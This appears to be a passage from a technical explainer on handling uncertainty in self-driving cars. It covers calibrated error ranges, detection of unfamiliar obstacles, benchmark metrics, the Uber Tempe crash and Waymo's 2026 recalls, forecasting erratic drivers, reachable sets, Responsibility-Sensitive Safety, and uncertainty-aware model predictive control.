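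In general, with n errors and an accepted failure rate α, engineers take the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 99.99% guarantee requires at least 9,999 errors, because with fewer the rank would exceed the number of errors. The errors should also come from separate encounters, since a thousand frames of the same van contain far less information than frames of a thousand different vans.

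The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 errors, the true figure for any one set usually lies between about 93.5% and 96.5%. The 95% is also an average over situations, which matters more for safety.

Suppose that distance errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in sunshine and 1.5 metres in snow. A range of about ±1 metre, set to cover the true distance 95% of the time in sunshine, then covers it only 49% of the time in snow. The car still reports "95%" because the calculation doesn't account for the weather. This change in the errors, called distribution shift, invalidates the guarantee because it makes large errors more likely than the old ranking implies.

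Adding snow to the calibration data does not make the range reliable in snow. If a tenth of the cases come from snow, the range widens to about ±1.27 metres. This covers the intended 95% of cases overall, but 99% in sunshine and only 60% in snow. Engineers can set a separate range for snow, but the car then has to rely on its sensor health checks to recognise snow. The car can also measure its recent errors by comparing early distance estimates with better ones from closer up, and widen the range when the errors are large. But this takes many comparisons, and a car that drives into a snow squall may need the wider range within a second.

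For classification, conformal prediction produces a set of labels, such as "bag or rock", instead of a range. The planner can then prepare for the most dangerous possibility in the set. But the set can contain only labels that the network was trained to recognize.

### Why a detector can miss a mattress

A typical detector divides its probability among a fixed list of classes, such as car, lorry, pedestrian and cyclist, plus "background". During training, anything unlabelled counts as background, including any mattress in the images. The network may therefore learn to assign mattresses a high background probability, and the planner may then treat a lane with a mattress in it as empty. The networks in an ensemble trained on the same labels can all make the same mistake. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* lists new classes of object among the causes of overconfident planning, along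 with fog and cameras that have slipped out of position.

Anomaly detection scores each pixel or lidar point by how badly it fits the scenes the network has learned. The simplest version flags places where no known class gets a high probability. Another learns the patterns of normal scenes, reconstructs what each place should look like, and flags large differences from the sensor data. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches at equal rates of false alarms. Reconstruction found additional objects that the class-based method had missed completely, and the final system uses both.

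An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts whether each one is filled, without identifying the object. Developers can take the correct answers for training from lidar recordings, so they don't have to anticipate every type of object, such as a mattress on the road. But knowing that a cell is filled isn't enough to tell whether the object is a harmless bag or a rock, or whether it is about to move.

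A purely geometric method needs even less training. Software fits a surface to the lidar points on the road and treats anything above that surface as an obstacle. Distance limits this approach. At a resolution of 0.2 degrees, neighbouring lidar points are 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so the football-sized lump in the street scene returns about one point per scan. A filter that removes isolated snowflakes would probably delete that point. The method can also misclassify a cloud of exhaust as a solid object.

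*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) combines two of these ideas by looking for places where a large pretrained model has low confidence and where depth estimated from a single camera shows something on the road. It does well with obstacles on the road surface, but its design ignores objects on pavements or in vegetation, even though an animal might run out from there.

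### What the benchmark scores mean on the road

Researchers mostly compare camera methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark with two tests. *SAFe* (2026), which proposes one such method, says that one test covers larger anomalies anywhere in the scene and the other covers small obstacles on the road. A standard measure of false alarms is FPR95, the share of normal pixels a method flags by mistake when its alarm threshold is set to flag 95% of the anomalous pixels.

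*LARAD* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 0.07% for small obstacles and 2.51% for larger anomalies, compared with 1.98% for the best competing method on larger anomalies. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 2.89% on the larger anomalies without retraining.

If the road fills a third of a two-million-pixel image, a method that wrongly flags 0.07% of road pixels produces about 470 false detections. A football 60 metres away covers only about 50 pixels when the camera has a 50-degree view and the image is about 2,000 pixels wide. The false pixels in one image could cover as much area as nine such footballs, although later software can discard many of them, for example by checking whether they persist from frame to frame.

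A method that finds 95% of the anomalous pixels can still miss more than 5% of the objects, because nearby objects cover more pixels than distant ones. A football at 10 metres covers 36 times as many pixels as one at 60 metres, so a method that flags only the near one finds 97% of the anomalous pixels but half of the footballs. It also misses the football for which an early warning would be most useful. The OoDIS benchmark addresses this by labelling individual objects.

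The scores also depend on which part of the image researchers evaluate. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the usual scores count only the road region and ignore mistakes elsewhere, so its own test adds a score for the full frame.

In lidar data, unknown objects are rarer still. *ReinSeg* (2026) uses the STU benchmark, whose test scans contain 193,879,969 points, of which 87,499 belong to anomalies, or about 45 in a scan of 99,000 points. A detector with an FPR95 of 1% would flag about 42 of those 45 and 989 normal points, so only 4% of the flagged points would be anomalies. The test also covers only the first 50 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h can stop within that distance on a wet road, but one at 108 km/h needs about 79 metres even on a dry road.

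Because real anomalies are scarce, researchers also create artificial ones. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) inserts computer models of bookshelves, wardrobes and other items into real scans. This provides plenty of test cases, but a detector may do well by detecting traces of the insertion. Truly new objects are also getting harder to find. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) defines an anomaly as something absent from the training data. If a method builds on a model trained on huge collections of web images, that data probably includes many mattresses, so a mattress would not count as an anomaly under this definition.

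### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its final report reconstructs what the software did. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h on a dry, lit road, and its system reported no sensor failure.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
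|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

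At that speed a car needs about 39 metres to stop on a dry road. Uber's software increased braking only gradually, which adds about 13 metres. Even so, the radar detected her roughly three seconds before the last chance to stop.

The system wasted that time because it discarded an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. Each time it reclassified the woman, it treated her as a new object with no known movement. The software assumed that unknown objects stood still and that vehicles and bicycles followed their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

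A better uncertainty estimate could have helped here. The repeated switching was strong evidence that the classification was unreliable. If the system had kept a probability for each class and one continuous track, it could have measured her steady walk towards the car's lane without first classifying her. A planner could then have slowed the car for any object on that course.

But the estimate would have made no difference without changes to the rest of the system. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second because it worried about false alarms. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the car was designed to alert the operator and slow gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture, including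 weak oversight of its operators, contributed to her distraction.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after a reclassification and removed the one-second delay. In a simulation using the original sensor data, the new version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the tracking fix contributed. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms without the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h.

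### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2026 involved only familiar objects. Cones and closure signs are common, but a car has to combine them to infer that a lane is closed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the June recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

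Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company doesn't state in its filing how many cars each cause affected.

Uncertainty estimates could help when a network fails to recognize a lane closure, provided that it still assigns the closure some probability. Part of Waymo's remedy works this way, with updated software that slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. Uncertainty estimates would not help if the network confidently classified the closed lane as open. Comparing cars might not expose this mistake either, because cars that run the same software can all make it.

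A planner can also make bad decisions because its priorities are wrong, even when its probability estimates are accurate. Suppose it assigns a loss of 5 to entering a closed lane and 10 to braking near another hazard. It will enter the lane even if perception reports a 100% probability that the lane is closed, and only changing the losses can correct that. A separate Waymo recall raises a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded lane and slowed but did not stop.

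Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars by 29 June. The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another software update on 6 November to reduce such incidents (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November.

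California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and on 19 November filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Without knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly, outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether the June update reduced it. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and keeping its cars off freeways.

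## Allowing for erratic human drivers

A human driver, unlike a closed lane, can react to what a self-driving car does. In the street scene, if the self-driving car brakes for the lump in its lane, the oncoming driver may take the growing gap as a chance to turn left. If the car keeps its speed, that driver may wait. The self-driving car therefore can't forecast the other driver's path first and then choose its own, because the driver's path can depend on that choice.

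The most dangerous behaviour is also rare. Nearly every driver stops at a red light, so a self-driving car may cross thousands of junctions before it meets one who doesn't. Driving habits also differ between places. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecasting model that was trained on American city traffic, where cars dominate, and then has to forecast the movements of scooters in Vietnam.

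### Several paths, each with a probability

If an oncoming car is equally likely to go straight or turn left, the average of the two paths runs between them, where the car will almost certainly not go. Most prediction networks therefore output several paths and give each a probability, such as 70% for going straight, 25% for turning left and 5% for stopping. Cooke and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty about intent from the variation within each path, since a driver who turns left may go faster or slower, or cut the corner. A network can represent that variation as a bell curve around each predicted position, and the curve is usually wider for positions further in the future.

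The number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of road users. If ten road users can each take three paths, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combined futures. A car can't examine them all several times a second, so developers program it to consider only the most probable, which rarely include a driver running a red light.

### How a good score can hide a red-light runner

Researchers score a forecast by comparing it with the path that the road user actually took. The usual measures, which *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) defines, use only the predicted path that comes closest:

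- the average error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole forecast
- the final error is that distance at the last moment of the forecast
- the miss rate is the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within 2 metres of the actual endpoint

The benchmark scores only a fixed number of the network's predicted paths, often six. If the network produces more, the benchmark uses the most probable ones, as *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. A path with a probability of 0.1% will usually be excluded, so keeping it doesn't improve the score.

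Suppose 1,000 cars approach a red light and one of them runs it. Forecaster A never predicts that a car will run the light. Forecaster B always reserves one of its predicted paths for that possibility, which makes its other paths slightly less accurate.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Final error for the 999 cars that stop | 0.5 m | 0.6 m |
| Final error for the car that runs the light | 40 m | 1 m |
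| Average final error | 0.54 m | 0.60 m |
| Miss rate | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average final error in the worst 20% of cases | 0.70 m | 0.60 m |

Forecaster A has the lower average error, although it misses the only dangerous car, which runs a red light. B has the better miss rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. *GContextFormer* (2025) also reports the average error in the worst 20% of cases, and B does better on that measure here. In a real test, the ordinary errors would vary much more, and 200 difficult but harmless cases could again obscure the error on the red-light runner.

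Some benchmarks also add a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final error in metres, where p is the probability that the network gave to the closest path. If B raises the probability of running the light from 0.1% to 2%, the penalty for that car falls from 0.998 to 0.960, which is equivalent to reducing the position error by about 4 centimetres. But with the losses used earlier for the bag and the rock, the same change is enough that a planner should brake instead of driving on.

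Similar error measures can also mislead when researchers apply them to the self-driving car's own planned path. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three planners with expert driving in 151 difficult scenes. The planner that stayed closest to the expert's path, with an average error of 2.44 metres, added a new threat in 65% of scenes. The one that strayed furthest, with an average error of 2.62 metres, did so in 51%. A small deviation towards a cyclist is more dangerous than a large one into an empty lane. But the researchers also counted poor driving that would not lead to a crash as a threat. Threats in their collision category appeared in 17% of scenes for the first planner and 9% for the second.

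More training data won't necessarily make a network predict rule-breaking, because it also learns how rarely drivers break the rules. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) therefore recommends watching for violations separately. One check is to calculate the deceleration a driver would need to stop at a red light, v²/(2d), where v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the stop line. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs 2.8 m/s² when it is 40 metres from the line, which is ordinary braking. At 20 metres it needs 5.6 m/s². If the car hasn't begun to slow by then, the self-driving car should predict that it will run the light, however rarely drivers do so.

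### Tests with careless and aggressive road users

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, handles erratic human driving. They gave the software the exact position of every road user, so sensor errors can't explain its crashes. It passed 6 of 14 tests. The table shows some of the simulator results, with each case run three times.

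| What the other road user does | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the road on foot away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Drifts into the car's lane from the opposite direction | 51 | 71% |
| Turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Enters a roundabout in front of the car | 74 | 46% |
| Crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Cuts in from the next lane | 36 | 0% |

The researchers chose many high-risk cases, so these are not crash rates for everyday traffic. They left out cases that no human driver could have handled.

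At roundabouts, the software relied on its right of way and reacted to an aggressive driver only once that driver was in its path. Elsewhere it was often too cautious, over-reacting 81% of the time to the car cutting in. It showed both faults at traffic lights. In simulation, it stopped on green for a car facing a red light, because its prediction module ignores traffic lights and predicted that the other car would keep going. On a test track, it slowed for a simulated car running a red light but still hit it.

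Autoware is a research platform, and Liu and colleagues note that it may not match commercial systems. They also tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which passed all ten of its tests at about 32 km/h. In five tests a car turned left across its path, and in the other five a child-sized dummy crossed the road. Ten passes are encouraging, but they can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26% in such cases. Tesla has since replaced that version.

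### Covering everything a driver could do

One way to allow for bad forecasts is to plan without them, using a reachable set. This set contains every place another road user could be at a given moment, whatever they decide to do. If a car can speed up or slow down by at most a, its position after t seconds can differ by up to ½at² in either direction from where it would be at constant speed. If a is 3 m/s², the difference is up to 1.5 metres after one second, 6 metres after two and 24 metres after four. A self-driving car that stays out of the set can't collide with that road user, provided the assumed limits are right.

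These reachable sets soon cover most of the road. A car that can accelerate sideways at 3 m/s² crosses a 3.5-metre lane in about a second and a half. On a two-lane road, any oncoming car could therefore swerve into the self-driving car's path, and a planner that had to avoid every reachable set would never let the two cars pass.

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot that guards against everything finds no safe move and stops. A car may also keep moving but fail to reach its destination. Cooke and colleagues describe one that skips every motorway exit on the way to the airport because changing lanes never looks safe enough. People can make the problem worse by exploiting the car's caution. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) points out that pedestrians quickly learn they can step in front of a machine that always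 stops.

Engineers can shrink the sets by removing whatever traffic law forbids. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) demonstrates this on a road with a no-passing sign by removing the oncoming lane from the set. The self-driving car can then use the road, but it loses protection against people who break the law. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses such sets to check a language model's decisions, guarantees that the car won't collide only while others follow the assumed traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover an encounter with a drunk driver on the wrong side of the road.

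Another option is to fit the set to each driver. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the car starts with a narrow set and enlarges it whenever a driver accelerates, brakes or swerves harder than the set allows. The paper compares three versions of the planner in simulated traffic.

| What the planner assumes about other drivers | Runs with a collision | Average speed |
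|---|---|---|
| One predicted path each | 27% | 19.9 m/s |
| Any acceleration up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 15.8 m/s |
| The range learned from each driver | 0% | 19.3 m/s |

The learned sets recovered most of the speed without causing a collision. The test may have been small, since the 27.27% collision rate in the first row is what three collisions in 11 runs would give. The guarantee also depends on the learned set being right. At the start, the set allows sideways acceleration of only 0.1 m/s², which moves a car 20 centimetres in two seconds, while a swerve at 3 m/s² moves it 6 metres. The planner enlarges the set as soon as it observes the swerve, but this may be too late if a calm driver's first sudden move comes at close range.

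### Assuming reasonable behaviour

Human drivers don't prepare for everything either. They trust oncoming cars to stay in their lane, but they keep a distance from the car in front in case it brakes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) turned this kind of reasonable care into mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Their rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited.

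For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst within set limits. The front car brakes at B, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time and then brakes at only b, the least it promises to achieve. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

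Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.5 + 0.25 metres during its response time, by which point it could be travelling at 26 m/s. It then needs 84.5 metres to stop, while the front car needs 39.1:

d = 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 = 58 metres

On a slippery road that halves both braking figures, the distance rises to

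d = 12.5 + 0.25 + 169 − 78.1 = 104 metres

If snow limits the car's view to 60 metres, the car can't confirm that it has such a gap. It would have to slow to about 18 m/s for the required gap to fit within its view, and slow further if something might be standing in the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. The car can check each road user separately and obey the strictest limit, so ten road users require ten checks instead of 59,049. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, considers such proofs the approach's distinctive feature, but he also asks what is still missing before they can show that a whole driving system is safe.

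The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than assumed. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the required distance on the dry road rises from 58 to 66 metres. If it hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the required distance is 97 metres. Raising B covers more of these cases, but an unlimited B would mean treating every moving car as stationary, which would bring back the freezing problem. The Mobileye researchers want regulators to set the values, with separate ones for wet roads, ice and snow, so the car would have to detect which surface it is on.

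Even the ordinary distance leaves room for others to cut in. If a driver moves into the 58-metre gap at the same speed and leaves only 30 metres, the rule requires the self-driving car to brake at 4 m/s² or more. After about a second, the car has slowed from 90 to about 76 km/h and the distance is safe again. In heavy traffic this could happen repeatedly, and each time the cars behind would have to brake as well.

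RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but it can't prevent every crash. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can't escape a neighbour who swerves into it. Under its rules, though, right of way is "given, not taken", so a car can't insist on it, and the car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Software that followed these rules would have to brake for an aggressive driver at a roundabout, where Autoware often kept going.

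### Trusting a forecast less when a driver departs from it

RSS makes the same assumptions about a careful driver and a reckless one. A car can instead begin by trusting its forecast and become more cautious when someone stops behaving as predicted. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, introduced an influential way to do this. Their model gives each possible action u a value Q(u), which is higher the better the action serves the person's presumed goal. The probability of an action is then proportional to

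exp(β·Q(u))

where β measures confidence in the model. When β is 0, all actions are equally probable. When it is large, the person almost certainly takes the action with the highest value. The robot estimates β from what it observes, using Bayes' rule.

Suppose a driver approaching a red light can either brake, with a value of 0, or carry on, with a value of −2. The probability of carrying on is 0.25% if β is 3 and 50% if β is 0. At first, the self-driving car assigns a 99% probability to β being 3 and 1% to β being 0.

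| What the car has observed | Chance that β is 0 | Forecast chance that the driver carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 0.7% |
| The driver carries on in one time step | 67% | 34% |
| The driver carries on in two time steps | 99.8% | 50% |

After the driver has twice acted in ways the model didn't predict, the forecast no longer rates braking as more likely than running the light, or the reverse, so the planner has to prepare for both.

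Fisac and colleagues tested the method with a small drone and people on foot. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone flying around them. When walkers stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than versions with fixed high or fixed low confidence, which came closer to the walkers. When walkers headed for a destination missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

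These results don't transfer directly to cars. The walkers moved at about 1 m/s, so the drone had time to revise its forecast. At 25 m/s, a car covers 12.5 metres in the half second it might need to detect that something is wrong. The method also needs an early sign that someone is behaving unexpectedly. If a driver slows for a red light as usual and then accelerates through it, the self-driving car has no evidence that its forecast is wrong until the last moment. And because the researchers replayed recorded walks, the people couldn't react to the drone.

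### Counting on others to react

Drivers can merge into dense traffic because others make room. A planner that treats everyone else's path as fixed may never find a gap, so several recent systems predict how others would respond to each move the car might make. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) does this with SMART, a model trained on recorded traffic. The planner simulates many possible manoeuvres, each with the reactions SMART predicts, and compares the results. Merging becomes an option if edging towards the next lane would probably lead the driver behind to slow down.

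Another approach uses game theory. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* fits a model to people meeting a real self-driving vehicle. The model is based on the game of chicken, in which two players approach each other and each prefers that the other gives way. Suppose a pedestrian assigns a loss of 1,000 to being hit and 10 to waiting. Stepping out is worthwhile as long as the chance that the car won't stop is below 1%, so a car that always stops will always have to wait. No manufacturer could defend a car that deliberately hits one pedestrian in a hundred as a deterrent, but the car could edge forward slowly, which makes stepping out less attractive without putting anyone in serious danger.

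Relying on another driver to react is dangerous when that driver doesn't react as expected. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s merges 15 metres ahead of a car doing 25 m/s. If the driver behind responds after one second and brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 11 metres and the cars don't collide. If that driver is looking at a phone and takes two seconds to respond, the same braking would need a gap of about 16 metres, so the cars collide.

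A planner can also learn to expect reactions that real drivers don't have. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, studied planners trained by self-play, in which copies of the same software drive all the cars in a simulator. Such a planner caused almost no collisions among its own copies, but about ten times as many among cars that followed a simple rule-based model. The gap didn't close even after 100 billion steps of training, because the copies had learned to fit each other's driving and the other cars drove differently.

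More cautious driving didn't always give better results. When the researchers adjusted one planner to be aggressive, normal or cautious, the aggressive version collided most often, but the cautious version collided slightly more often than the normal one. They suspect that hesitating in dense traffic creates dangerous situations. In the busiest scenes, all five planners in their main comparison also scored lower among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. The score falls to zero if a car doesn't reach its destination, and cars that kept giving way blocked the road. The most careful of the planners, which can't change lanes, scored 34 out of 100 among aggressive drivers and 17 among cautious ones.

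When the same study tested SMART as a planner, SMART collided markedly more often among cautious drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues take this as a sign that it poorly predicts how people yield, which is a concern for any system that uses SMART to predict reactions.

Training with more varied traffic can help. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) mixed simulated road users that react to the car with recorded ones that don't. The recorded ones keep the car from learning that everyone will always make way. This mix cut collisions by up to 27% on the nuScenes data and by up to 79.5% in dense traffic, compared with training on recordings alone.

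A car can also test how another driver reacts before relying on that reaction. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) proposes a planner that chooses moves partly for what they reveal, much as a human driver drifts towards the lane line to see whether the car behind drops back. The planner keeps strict safety limits while the other driver's intentions are unclear and relaxes them as evidence builds. This combines Fisac and colleagues' idea of adjustable confidence with planning that anticipates other drivers' responses. A driver who makes room for the first small move may still change their mind, so the car needs to be able to abandon a merge at any point before it is complete.

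## Choosing speed and path under uncertainty

A car may have to abandon a merge halfway, so it has to keep reconsidering its options as the measurements change. Uncertainty-aware control bases the car's speed and path on all the situations that are plausible given the car's perception and prediction, not only on the best guess.

### Planning a few seconds ahead

Most of these methods build on model predictive control (MPC). The controller uses a simple model of the car to predict where different series of steering and braking commands would take it over the next few seconds. It picks the best-scoring series that stays within set limits, carries out only the first command, and repeats the calculation with new measurements.

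A basic cost adds up four terms over the steps of the plan:

J = Σ [w₁·y² + w₂·(v − v_ref)² + w₃·a² + w₄·(a − a_prev)²]

Here y is the distance from the lane centre, v the speed, v_ref the desired speed, a the acceleration and a_prev the acceleration one step earlier. The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each term matters. The controller can give up some comfort to go faster, but the limits rule out any plan that leaves the lane or needs more grip than the road offers.

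A plan that covers only a few seconds can leave the car unable to stop in time. At 20 m/s on snow, three seconds of braking at 2 m/s² still leave the car travelling at 14 m/s, and it needs another 49 metres to stop. A three-second plan could therefore respect every limit and still end with the car too close to a wall to stop. Designers prevent this by requiring the plan's last step to leave the car able to stop on road known to be clear. If a later calculation fails, the car can follow the previous plan to its end and then stop.

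Basic MPC treats every estimate as exact. If the perception system estimates that an obstacle is 30 metres away, a car with a half-second delay and 7 m/s² of braking is allowed up to 17.3 m/s, the fastest speed from which it could stop within that distance. If the estimate is as likely to be too long as too short, the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance at that speed half the time.

### Worst-case bounds and tubes

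Robust MPC assumes that errors never exceed a fixed bound and accepts only plans that work for every error within it, regardless of how often each error occurs. If the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 6 metres, the car plans for 24 metres and drives at no more than 15.2 m/s.

Over a longer plan, small errors can add up. Suppose wind, wheel slip and position errors can push the car up to 10 centimetres sideways in each cycle. Over 30 cycles that could amount to 3 metres, almost the width of a lane. But the car also steers back, and tube MPC takes this into account. A second, simpler controller constantly corrects towards the planned path. If a share a of the old error survives each cycle and the new push is at most W, an error that starts at zero never exceeds

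r = W/(1 − a)

With W at 0.1 metres and a at 0.8, r is half a metre. The car's centre then stays inside a "tube" of that radius around the planned path. A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so the planned path can stray up to 0.3 metres from the lane's centre. Engineers can calculate the tube in advance, which leaves little extra work for the car's computer.

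If a slippery surface doubles the push to 0.2 metres, the tube's radius grows to 1 metre and no path fits in the lane. Driving more slowly helps, because the car drifts less in each cycle. W is hard to choose because a bound taken from summer test drives is too small for ice, but raising it to cover ice makes the car drive very slowly even in summer.

Researchers can also train a controller against an opponent instead of setting a bound by hand. Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, did this for lane-keeping, using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn a reward. The controller tries to maximise its total reward while a second network tries to minimise it:

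max over π, min over π′, of E[Σ γᵗ·rₜ]

Here π is the controller's strategy, π′ the opponent's, rₜ the reward at step t, and γ a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The car executes a mixture of the two networks' commands, 90% from the controller and 10% from the opponent, so the controller learns to cope with a car that doesn't follow commands exactly, as happens on a slippery road.

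The researchers trained four controllers in the CARLA simulator, with artificial snowflakes and missing lane markings, and tested them on 50 random routes. The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the lane centre, a measure that counts large deviations more heavily than small ones.

| Controller | Distance from lane centre |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.42 m |
| Trained against an opponent | 0.34 m |
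| Opponent, plus a memory of recent measurements | 0.27 m |
| Opponent, plus a network that takes in the camera image directly | 0.23 m |

The opponent accounts for the first improvement, and changes to the network account for the others. But the test surface was not very slippery. Aghdasian and colleagues set the friction coefficient to 0.5, while VLM-CASE, the weather-adapting system introduced earlier, uses 0.4 for a wet road and 0.2 for snow. Aghdasian and colleagues also report no crash rate. The same controller did better in a test with a small robot car on mats with oil patches and artificial snow, but the paper gives no figures for that test.

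Training against an opponent prepares the car for the disturbances that opponent found but, unlike a correct tube, doesn't prove anything about the worst case.

### Limiting the chance of a collision

A chance constraint accepts that a bad event can happen but keeps its probability below a limit ε:

P(obstacle closer than the stopping distance) ≤ ε

If the errors follow a bell curve, the car can satisfy this by planning for a shorter distance,

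d_plan = d − z·σ

where d is the estimated distance, σ its standard deviation, and z a number that depends on ε. For a limit of 0.1%, z is 3.09. With an obstacle estimated at 30 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, the car plans for 23.8 metres and may drive at about 15 m/s. If fog or spray raises the standard deviation to 6 metres, it plans for 11.5 metres and may drive at about 9.6 m/s. The best guess has not changed, but the car has to slow by more than a third.

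This result depends heavily on the bell curve. Cantelli's inequality gives a limit that holds for errors of any shape, as long as the estimate is right on average:

P(true distance ≤ d − k·σ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

The right-hand side falls to 0.1% when k is √999, or about 31.6. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the margin is then 63 metres, but the obstacle is only 30 metres away.

| Assumed errors, with σ = 2 m | Margin | Distance planned for | Highest speed |
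|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 6.2 m | 23.8 m | 15.1 m/s |
| Mostly a narrow bell curve, but 1% from one with σ = 10 m | 12.8 m | 17.2 m | 12.4 m/s |
| Any shape with a single peak | 42 m | none | none |
| Any shape | 63 m | none | none |

All four rows have the same average error and standard deviation, so the difference between 15 m/s and no permitted speed comes entirely from the assumed shape of the error distribution. Cantelli's limit allows for errors that are tiny almost every time but enormous once in a thousand. A lidar can have similar errors if it usually measures to within centimetres but occasionally mistakes a snowflake for the target.

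If a car assumes a plain bell curve but its errors follow the distribution in the second row, its 6.2-metre margin fails in 0.29% of cases, which exceeds the 0.1% limit. Engineers would struggle to notice this, because a thousand recorded errors contain on average only one far enough out in the tail to matter.

A limit of 0.1% is also less strict than it sounds. If a car meets ten obstacles a day and drives right at the limit, it will hit one about every 100 days. Tightening the limit to one in ten million raises z to 5.2, which lowers the speed only from 15.1 to 13.4 m/s. The drop is this small only because the calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which falls off very steeply. Nobody can confirm that large errors are really that rare without recording far more than ten million errors.

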